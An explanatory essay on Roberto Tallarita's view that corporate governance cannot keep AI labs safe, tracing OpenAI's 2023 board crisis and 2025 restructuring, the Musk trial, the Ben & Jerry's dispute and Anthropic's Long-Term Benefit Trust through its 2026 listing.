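# Roberto Tallarita on whether corporate governance can keep AI labs safe

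## What Tallarita argued in 2023

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who controls a company, for whose benefit, and who can remove whom. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, wrote unusual rules for themselves because they doubted that the profit motive would keep their products safe. In December 2023, Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard Law School, examined in Harvard Business Review whether such rules can work. OpenAI's nonprofit board had just dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) drew "five lessons — and one dire warning" from the episode. Tallarita warned that no company structure can replace government control of catastrophic risk.

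Tallarita spent more than a decade working on corporate deals in Europe and the United States before turning to research, according to Harvard Law School's profile, *Roberto Tallarita*. The doubts in the article go back to *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), which he wrote with Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard colleague. They argued that executives and directors have strong incentives to raise shareholder value and little incentive to help anyone else at shareholders' expense. As a result, they argued, corporate promises to look after employees, customers and the public would achieve little and might delay laws that would help.

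### Whom a board answers to

A board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it makes or approves the largest decisions. In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, who owe them fiduciary duties (legal duties of care and loyalty). Shareholders enforce these duties by voting and by suing. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. An ordinary board that turned down a profitable but dangerous product would therefore run little legal risk, but a larger risk of losing the next election.

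Founders who want their company to consider more than profit can choose a different legal form. The mildest option is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, explains why this duty is weaker than it sounds. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce it, so the other people affected have no right to do so. The business judgment rule also protects directors' decisions about how to balance these interests.

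A nonprofit goes further, because it has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and usually only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue them. A nonprofit may also control a for-profit subsidiary and sell shares in it to investors while keeping the power to choose the subsidiary's directors, as OpenAI did. A trust can have a similar role if it holds a special class of shares with the right to elect directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue a careless trustee, but a trust that serves a declared purpose has none, so its creator has to name somebody else to enforce it. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the term "mission guardians" for people in such positions, whom investors do not choose and who may override investors for the sake of the company's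 mission.

### Constraining investors and executives

Tallarita's first lesson is that a company serious about a social purpose cannot rely on ordinary corporate governance and "must constrain the power of both investors and executives" (quoted in Gavin Hinks, *Avoiding AI Catastrophe Is "Beyond Corporate Governance"*, Board Agenda, 2023). The case for constraining investors is that profit and safety sometimes conflict, and with as much money at stake as there is in AI, profit will usually win.

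The case for constraining executives is less obvious, but the 2020 paper helps explain it. Many people who want companies to treat outsiders better propose freeing managers from shareholder pressure. Bebchuk and Tallarita replied that this mainly serves the managers, because it makes them less accountable without giving them any new reason to care about outsiders. A lab that silenced its investors but left its chief executive unchecked would still be controlled by someone with their own interests to protect. If a lab constrains both, the board holds the power, and much depends on who the directors are and what motivates them.

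### Amoral drift

In his second lesson, Tallarita warned that inventive structures will struggle to contain the profit motive, so even a company that restrains both groups on paper may not stay restrained. He called this tendency amoral drift, a term he borrowed from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. He allowed that a "waterproof solution" might exist, but added that "no corporate planner has come up with one", as Board Agenda reports.

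In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) observed that shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. They asked why the companies these people own would act as if nobody cared about anything but money. They answered with a model in which each owner gives some weight, a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, to the harm a company does, but only when the owner feels responsible for the decision.

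Suppose, as an invented example, that a company is worth 100 and has 100 shareholders with one share each. They vote on a harmful policy that would add 20 to the company's value and do 50 of harm to people outside it. A shareholder who imagines casting the deciding vote compares their share of the gain, 0.2, with a share of the harm, 0.5, multiplied by λ. The harm outweighs the gain if λ is above 0.4, so the policy fails if most shareholders count a stranger's loss at even half of their own.

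Now a bidder who cares only about money offers 110 for the whole company, planning to adopt the policy and keep the remaining 10. The bidder will buy every share offered, and announces that after winning a majority it will force out the remaining shareholders at a lower price, say 105. Each shareholder can get 1.10 for a share worth 1.00, and knows that their own sale won't decide the outcome. If the bid fails, selling still makes money, since the seller can buy back in at 1.00. If it succeeds, a shareholder who held out gets 1.05 instead of 1.10, and the policy goes ahead anyway. So the shareholders sell, including those who would have voted against the policy.

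An investor who bought the harmful company to clean it up would have to pay at least 120 and would end up with a company worth 100. Every well-meaning investor would prefer that another investor took that loss. (Hart and Zingales also assume that the buyer gets no lasting satisfaction from having done good, and they accept that one could question this.) Takeovers therefore push companies only toward the harmful policy, and a board that hopes to stay independent has reason to adopt that policy before a bidder does.

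Hart and Zingales acknowledged limits to how far this applies today. Delaware's courts have made it very hard to force out the last shareholders at a much lower price. Most boards can also use a "poison pill", a defence that makes a hostile purchase so expensive that the bidder in effect has to win a shareholder vote first, and in that vote shareholders can again act on their consciences. Hart and Zingales argue that the drift continues because directors and fund managers wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximise share value.

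They also reviewed the defences open to a founder and had reservations about nearly all of them. A charter cannot describe the right decision for every future situation. A mission statement, which is roughly what a public benefit corporation has, is hard to sue over. A self-perpetuating board of like-minded people works well in charities, but in a business it also protects incompetent managers. They viewed more favourably the arrangement at Carlsberg, the Danish brewer, where a charitable foundation holds a large block of shares. They preferred to let shareholders vote on company policy.

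That preference is hard to reconcile with Tallarita's first lesson, since it would give investors more say, not less. But it works only where the typical shareholder cares enough about the harm, and the early owners of an AI lab are venture capital funds and large technology companies, unlike the conscientious small savers in the model. The takeover story also fits such a lab badly. In 2023 OpenAI had no dispersed public shareholders, and nobody could have taken control of its nonprofit parent by buying shares. Tallarita borrowed the name and the direction of the drift, but he needed other mechanisms to explain it. Matteo Gatti (2024) reports two in his Jotwell review, *What Corporate Governance for AI?*

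One is hiring, since an investor with no vote in a lab can still offer jobs to the people who run it. Tallarita compared this to buying the company without paying its shareholders. Gatti quotes his reason, which is that talent and knowledge can be "acquired and redeployed free from these constraints". A charter's rules bind a legal entity, but much of an AI lab's value lies in what its employees know, and they can resign. The bidder in the illustration above had to come up with 110. A rival who hires the staff pays salaries and perhaps some shares, and a poison pill can't prevent the hiring.

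Tallarita also argued that the need for capital works against strict limits on profit. If lawyers did manage to write a contract that kept a lab from ever pursuing profit, he expected that lab to raise much less money than competitors that stayed ambiguous about future profits, because investors want profits. Labs with vague rules would then grow faster and, after a few rounds of fundraising, be the ones at the frontier, even if no one betrayed a commitment. The need for capital may also explain why the rules are loosely drafted in the first place. Tallarita suggested that the people who planned OpenAI's structure had no real incentive to make the prohibition airtight.

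The hiring argument seems harder to answer than the capital argument, which shows that a strict lab will raise less money than a vague one, but not that it will raise too little to compete. The size of the gap depends on how many investors will accept limits to own part of a very promising company.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, credits Tallarita with first applying amoral drift to AI companies, and extends the idea. It argues that employees and suppliers are often the strongest source of profit pressure in an AI lab, although writers on corporate purpose usually treat them as victims of that pressure, through lower wages or worse terms. A young company cannot pay top researchers or a cloud-computing supplier fully in cash, so it pays them partly in equity, meaning a stake in future profits. The chapter calls these people and firms "superstakeholders".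 Shares that may multiply in value make a riskier strategy attractive to a researcher who would want a stable employer if paid only a salary. At OpenAI, employees could sell their shares at a price that valued the company at $29 billion in one sale and $80 billion in another about a year later.

Superstakeholders have leverage that ordinary investors lack, because they can cripple the company by leaving or by switching off its computers. If this is right, OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong group. They took power from shareholders but gave the same profit motive to people the company could not do without. The chapter offers its reading of the OpenAI crisis as speculation, and loyalty to a chief executive or anger at an unexplained dismissal could also turn a workforce against its board and would look much the same from outside. Still, the idea fills a gap in the hiring argument.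 A rival's offer is dangerous only if the staff want to accept it, and they have a reason to if a safety-minded board might make their shares worthless.

### Giving directors a reason

Tallarita's third lesson is that independent directors, the usual remedy for a captured board, are not enough. Because they have no job at the company and no tie to its investors, they are free to pursue safety or to do nothing. Companies therefore also need mechanisms that "encourage directors to pursue the social goal", in the article's words as quoted by Board Agenda. These might include outside scrutiny of board decisions and incentives tied to the social goal.

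Many American states have laws that let directors weigh the interests of employees and communities when they sell a company. In their 2020 paper, Bebchuk and Tallarita looked at what corporate leaders in those states bargained for in such sales. The leaders got benefits for shareholders and for themselves, and made little use of their bargaining power to protect anyone else. This is good evidence that letting directors protect other groups is not enough to make them do it. It is weaker evidence about mission guardians, since shareholders had elected those directors and could reward them, whereas a guardian with no financial stake has less to gain from a high sale price.

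Gatti explains why the problem is peculiar to social goals. Ordinary companies run on very incomplete contracts. Shareholders give directors money and wide discretion, and judges mostly stay out. This works tolerably well for investors because other pressures push managers to serve them. A company that disappoints will struggle to raise capital or may be taken over, and executive pay rises with the share price. No comparable pressure pushes managers towards safety, and attempts to tie pay to social or environmental targets have had poor results. Unless somebody finds a better way to reward managers, Gatti concludes, the only workable course is to write more specific contracts that impose social directives on the board. Gatti is not very confident in this approach, because there are few precedents to copy and corporate lawyers work for the managers and investors who pay them, which leaves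 it unclear who would represent the public in negotiations.

Tallarita (2024) had rejected the strong form of this proposal a few months earlier, in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose*. He accepted that a contract could ban particular transactions, such as selling a lab's technology to a for-profit firm or granting stock options to its executives. But he argued that no contract can settle whom to appoint as chief executive, when to dismiss that person, or how to weigh business against safety in unforeseen cases, and that a lab bound so tightly could not compete. "A contractual straitjacket is simply a non-starter," he wrote. He wanted labs to disclose as much as listed companies do about ownership, pay and major contracts, and to give outsiders both the power to enforce the mission and a strong motive to use it. He admitted that the design problem might have no solution.

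Tallarita has since made the point more generally in an interview with Siegenthaler (2026) in *Faculty Features*. He drew on the legal philosopher Wesley Hohfeld, who held that a legal duty exists only if someone else has a matching right. Most schemes for socially responsible companies, Tallarita said, permit managers to do good and then rely on their goodwill. By this test, he and Gatti disagree less. Gatti's list of possible contract terms includes letting affected groups appoint directors or sue on the company's behalf, and both would give a right to someone outside management. They still disagree about how much one can write down in advance.

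### Profit as an ally, and who sits on the board

Tallarita's fourth lesson is to make safety profitable. He left open whether companies can keep AI safe by their own rules, but argued that their best chance was to "strike an alliance with the profit motive", as Board Agenda quotes him. Gatti notes that Tallarita gave no plan for doing this, though he thought it more promising than trying to curb greed and ambition.

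The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests that a lab could pay its staff in shares whose number shrinks when the company misses safety goals. Someone would have to measure safety, and if the board does it, a board that has drifted from the mission could judge its own work too generously. Such awards also usually pay out after three years, while the worst dangers may take decades to appear. A lab could also borrow on unusual terms. One type of bond requires no repayment if the company meets its social goals. Another carries low interest but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which dilutes existing shareholders. The lab could use the borrowed money to pay people in cash and so create fewer superstakeholders. But few investors will buy debt on such terms, which is the same shortage of patient money that Tallarita identifies in his argument about capital.

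Markets reward a lab for avoiding failures that its customers notice, such as a model that leaks data or gives bad answers. A more basic problem is that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who aren't the lab's customers, so the lab's sales don't reflect their interest in preventing it.

Tallarita's fifth lesson is that AI companies should make board composition a top priority and look for cognitive distance, which is how far directors' ways of seeing a problem differ from one another's and from those of the people who run the company. According to Board Agenda's account of the article, the board that dismissed Altman contained many AI experts and may have had too little cognitive distance. The board that replaced it drew more on mainstream business and may also have had too little. Tallarita argued that AI companies should aim for more distance than conventional firms do, and that their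 boardroom norms should "aggressively reward time commitment and robust open-minded discussion".

This is the least developed of the five. Tallarita gives two boards of nearly opposite make-up the same diagnosis, and it is hard to say what a board with enough distance would look like, or how anyone would recognise it before a crisis. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* even points the other way on one matter, suggesting that OpenAI's directors may have misjudged the reaction to the dismissal because they were too far from the staff's daily life and from the company's dependence on Microsoft, its main investor and computing supplier. Part-time outsiders can easily bring both a different outlook and ignorance of the business, so the demand for directors' time is at least as important as the demand for variety.

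## OpenAI's nonprofit board, from the 2023 firing to the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations. Its founders, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wanted it to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donations could not pay for their plans. In 2019 the board moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and held 49 per cent of the subsidiary, according to Fried and Reiter's detailed 2026 paper on the crisis. The nonprofit, employees and other investors owned the rest.

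Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any profit above that cap would go to the nonprofit. They had no vote on who ran the company. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary completely and chose their own successors. Their mission was to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) that benefits everyone. OpenAI advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

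On paper, this structure constrained investors about as tightly as Tallarita could ask, but it constrained executives much less. In November 2023, three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

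### Five days in November

At noon on 17 November, all the other directors except Brockman told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had a few minutes' notice of the announcement. Brockman resigned in protest, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

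Microsoft, other investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, and OpenAI's own managers pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". This answer was legally defensible, since the directors had no obligation to make money for anyone.

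On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman was the "only path" to defending the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to run a new AI research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman and now said publicly that he regretted it.

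The board gave in and announced on 22 November that Altman would return as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat, and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the new board, and Altman regained his board seat the following March.

This closely fits Tallarita's argument about hiring. Neither the profit cap nor the nonprofit's mission would have applied to the staff's work at Microsoft. No court or shareholder overruled the board, which kept its full legal power over OpenAI but stood to lose nearly everyone who worked there.

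The decisive pressure came more from employees than from investors. Investors lobbied over the weekend without success, but the board reversed itself within two days of the employees' letter threatening to leave. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson (2024), in *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, called the revolt "informal unionization without the actual union". Employees with shares had a financial reason to sign, but Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. If she was at all typical, the threat of a mass departure turned even some of the board's natural allies against it.

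### Trust or safety

The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" and said it did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old directors had acted within their discretion but had hurried, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024), the directors also had not realised that firing him would "destabilize" the company.

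If that is right, the episode is a poor example of profit overriding safety, because the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous product. The review deserves some caution, since OpenAI released only a summary, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, and the committee in charge belonged to a board that existed because Altman had won.

Trust and safety are also hard to separate on a board like this one. Outside directors learn about a lab's risks largely from its chief executive, so if they can't believe him, they can't judge whether the lab's products are safe. Toner and McCauley made roughly this point in their reply to the review, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024): "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable."

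Former directors repeated the complaint under oath in 2026, when a lawsuit by Musk came to trial in Oakland, California. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million before falling out with his co-founders, and he accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission to enrich themselves. In recorded testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said she had believed the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors", but the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

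Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that Sutskever testified he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Altman answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy.

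The release of GPT-4 in India was one of the red flags that led to the 2023 firing, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, said no board could accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely said it needed none. But Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume those facts.

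Overall, the testimony supports the less obvious half of Tallarita's first lesson, which concerns executives. The directors described a chief executive they could not supervise, and said much less about investors who wanted more profit.

No court has decided whether they were right. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Musk promised to appeal.

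Tallarita wanted motivated outsiders to enforce a lab's mission. Musk was motivated, but he also owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI argued that he was trying to damage a rival. A lawsuit filed by a competitor four years after his last donation is a haphazard way to protect the public. AIChief's *Musk’s lawsuit puts OpenAI’s safety to the test* reports that McCauley told the court that failures like those at OpenAI call for stronger government regulation. Tallarita's article reaches the same conclusion.

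### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits. The nonprofit would have kept a large shareholding but lost control. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had made new funding conditional on ending the cap, much as one would expect from Tallarita's argument about capital. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could object. After talks with them OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and it completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

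The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. Microsoft holds 27 per cent, and employees and other investors hold 47 per cent. The Foundation also owns a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them, so its power does not depend on the size of its stake. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any year if holders of two-thirds of their voting power agree, but the Foundation chooses the replacements.

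The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the main terms:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. On other matters the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation applies.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
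- The committee's chair, at first the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a transaction at the Foundation's expense.

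This is clearly stronger than the December 2024 plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but still "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

The comparison with 2023 is closer. The old directors could put the mission first in every decision, while the new company's directors have to do so only on safety and security, and the profit cap is gone. In exchange, the company's charter now gives safety priority, a named committee can stop a release, and a public official gets advance notice of major changes. Gatti recommended specific terms of this kind. Two attorneys general had to pressure OpenAI into accepting them, which fits Tallarita's doubts about the people who plan such structures.

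The memorandum also has gaps. It entitles the attorney general to notice of a change but gives no express veto, although the office keeps its ordinary powers over charities. The Foundation keeps control only while it holds its special shares, and its board may give them up.

A more common objection is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company. These directors therefore have to seek returns for shareholders while also protecting humanity from the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the agreement offers better protection than earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

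The attorneys general had seen the problem. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two Foundation directors, including whoever held Kolter's post, had to be off the company's board within a year. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees at Anthropic, who attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment fits Delaware's condition, but it does not obviously satisfy California's memorandum, which asks for a "current" director to step back from the company's board. Either way, having two such directors on a board of eight or nine separates the two boards only slightly.

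The other objection is that the committee would step in only after Altman or someone he designates has made a decision. Under OpenAI's safety rules, as Stokel-Walker describes them, an internal group of staff assesses a new model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or his designee decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but it would be going against the chief executive while relying heavily on his staff for evidence. McCauley complained that in 2023 the board could not trust what management told it. Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings helps only if that board is well informed.

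The new terms also don't address the employees' threat to quit, which defeated the board in 2023. An attorney general can insist that directors put safety first but cannot make engineers stay, and those engineers now own shares with no limit on their value. The committee's power to halt a release is probably most useful for imposing a short delay or an extra safeguard, which few people would resign over. If the committee kept blocking a very profitable model, employees might threaten to quit again.

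### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter think critics have overlooked the danger that mission guardians will do too much. The usual worry, for which they cite Tallarita among others, is that guardians will do too little because they give in to investors, founders and employees. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they argue that guardians also answer to nobody and have no reward that depends on serving the mission well. Guardians may therefore harm investors and set back their own cause at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

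Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to keep a board on which nine of the eleven members chose their own successors. Unilever ran the business and appointed the chief executive, while the independent directors were responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. The two sides disagreed often but kept their disputes private for about twenty years. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

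In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the Israeli businessman who made and sold its ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. The directors said sales in the territories conflicted with the company's values. The chief executive added a promise to the announcement that the company would stay in Israel by other means, and the board publicly disowned that promise. Israeli law forbids sellers from refusing customers because of where they live, so in practice Ben & Jerry's could not leave the territories without also leaving Israel.

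More than thirty American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The licensee, whose licence the directors had tried to end, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by making him the permanent owner of the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, which imposed term limits that forced out the board's chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned.

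The reversal is well documented, but the cost to Unilever is less certain. Fried and Reiter report that a fall in its share price wiped out almost $10 billion. A later Fortune article, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino 2026), puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over several months. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the announcement, and a news story Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributed it to rising commodity prices. They also mention the departure of Unilever's chief executive, which the press connected with a failed deal involving the drug company GSK. The boycott surely cost Unilever something, though nobody has separated its effect from those of the other factors. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.

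Fried and Reiter see the same two problems at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed the investors' stake, and afterwards Altman was back in charge, most of the directors were gone, and Sutskever and Murati eventually left to found competitors. Campbell testified that OpenAI also broke up two of its safety teams in 2024.

The first half of this claim needs qualifying, because the investors were in danger but did very well. At the 2026 trial OpenAI's lawyer valued the nonprofit's stake at about $200 billion, which implies a company worth more than $700 billion if the stake is 26 per cent. The harm to safety is more plausible but hard to prove. Amoral drift alone could have led OpenAI to neglect safety research, and Campbell had watched the company turn towards commercial products over several years. The firing may have sped this up by removing the directors most likely to object.

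Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either crisis. But ordinary boards also fire chief executives they no longer trust, and Peregrine, Louthian and Elson thought a lack of candour could justify firing one. OpenAI's board differed in being willing to let the company collapse rather than take Altman back, though that willingness lasted about two days once the staff threatened to leave.

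Fried and Reiter disagree with Tallarita mainly about the remedy. He wanted investors constrained, but they think directors whom investors can never remove are themselves a hazard. They prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of shareholders can dismiss the guardians. They doubt that OpenAI's current directors will repeat the 2023 firing soon, but expect the risk to grow as new people with unforeseen priorities take over, as happened at Ben & Jerry's.

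Their evidence nevertheless supports much of what Tallarita feared. In both companies the guardians attempted a great deal and lost, in one case to an owner who controlled the business and in the other to employees who could leave. So "too much" is a better description of what the directors attempted than of what they achieved. Both accounts also trace the trouble to the directors' weak incentives. It is too early to say which failure is more likely, because there are only two companies to judge from and one of them had two fairly quiet decades.

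Fried and Reiter add that governments should not rely even on effective guardians, because a lab without guardians can take up a profitable but dangerous project that another lab gives up. They expect few companies to copy OpenAI's structure. Gioino reports that Sutskever and Murati, who know that structure well, did not appoint guardians when they founded their own AI companies.

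## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, from its design to the stock market

Anthropic appointed guardians of its mission but gave them a narrower job than OpenAI's nonprofit directors had in 2023. The trustees' main power is to choose directors, and they do not run the company or sit on its board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who designed this arrangement with Anthropic, argued for it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

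### The designers' case

The lawyers wrote that Anthropic's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and thought that laws and norms did not yet restrain AI companies as they do the makers of other powerful technologies. The founders also believed that a lab could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales. They therefore wanted a structure that would commit the company to safety and still let investors profit. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, they did not cap returns.

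Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public's interests but face little pressure to do so. It created the Trust to supply that pressure. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit against its mission when a decision would have consequences far beyond the company. A director who needs the votes of people with no stake in the profits has a reason besides conscience to care about safety. This arrangement is close to what Tallarita recommends in his third lesson, though Anthropic adopted it some months before he published the lesson.

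The Trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which has almost no financial value. Under the original plan, these shares would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. The trustees also get advance notice of certain major actions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer who studied the company's charter, gives the examples of handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares.

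Anthropic chose the first five trustees. The trustees now choose their successors, after consulting the directors and the chief executive, and serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. They hold no equity in the company (Anthropic, 2026). Morley and colleagues do not mention whether Anthropic pays the trustees. Trustees can ask for any information they reasonably need, though the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets.

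The design also protects investors from the trustees. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers call "a kind of failsafe". The required supermajority grows over time, which is meant to make the commitment firmer as the technology becomes more powerful.

The Trust's weak point is enforcement, because Anthropic gave the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, the same parties whose interest in profit the Trust is supposed to counterbalance. Tallarita took from Hohfeld the test that a duty needs someone with a matching right. By that test, the trustees have a real duty to shareholders but a much weaker one to the public.

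### What the trustees have done

The trustees' most visible work has been making appointments. Since February 2026 they have had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. On 14 April Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in a post reproduced by Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The post did not mention a majority, but loops' list of who chose whom implies one. Narasimhan joined Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and a fourth director in one of the Trust's seats. (For Liddell this is an inference, since Anthropic did not announce who had picked him.)

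The fourth director chosen by the Trust resigned in May, so the Trust's majority lasted only a few weeks. The seat was still empty in late October, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break most ties. For at least five months, the trustees had the right to choose a majority of the board but did not use it. They may have been looking for the right person, but an investor with the same right would probably have filled the seat faster.

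Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, followed in October. The fifth seat was vacant. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the Trust should have, but none of these four made a career in it, unlike Paul Christiano, an early trustee. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

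The best evidence of how the trustees act when safety is expensive might be Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on the safeguards its models need. The revision reportedly loosened a commitment to stop development. The Trust's role in the change is unconfirmed. Its appointees did not become a majority of the board until about two months later, so they could not have outvoted the other directors.

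### Who chooses the directors of the listed company

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of stock, which separate votes from money:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9 per cent on general matters | Yes |
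| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

The founders' majority was new. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked existing shareholders to approve it before the listing. Most of the seven must agree on how to vote the founders' single share, so any four of them control it, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares.

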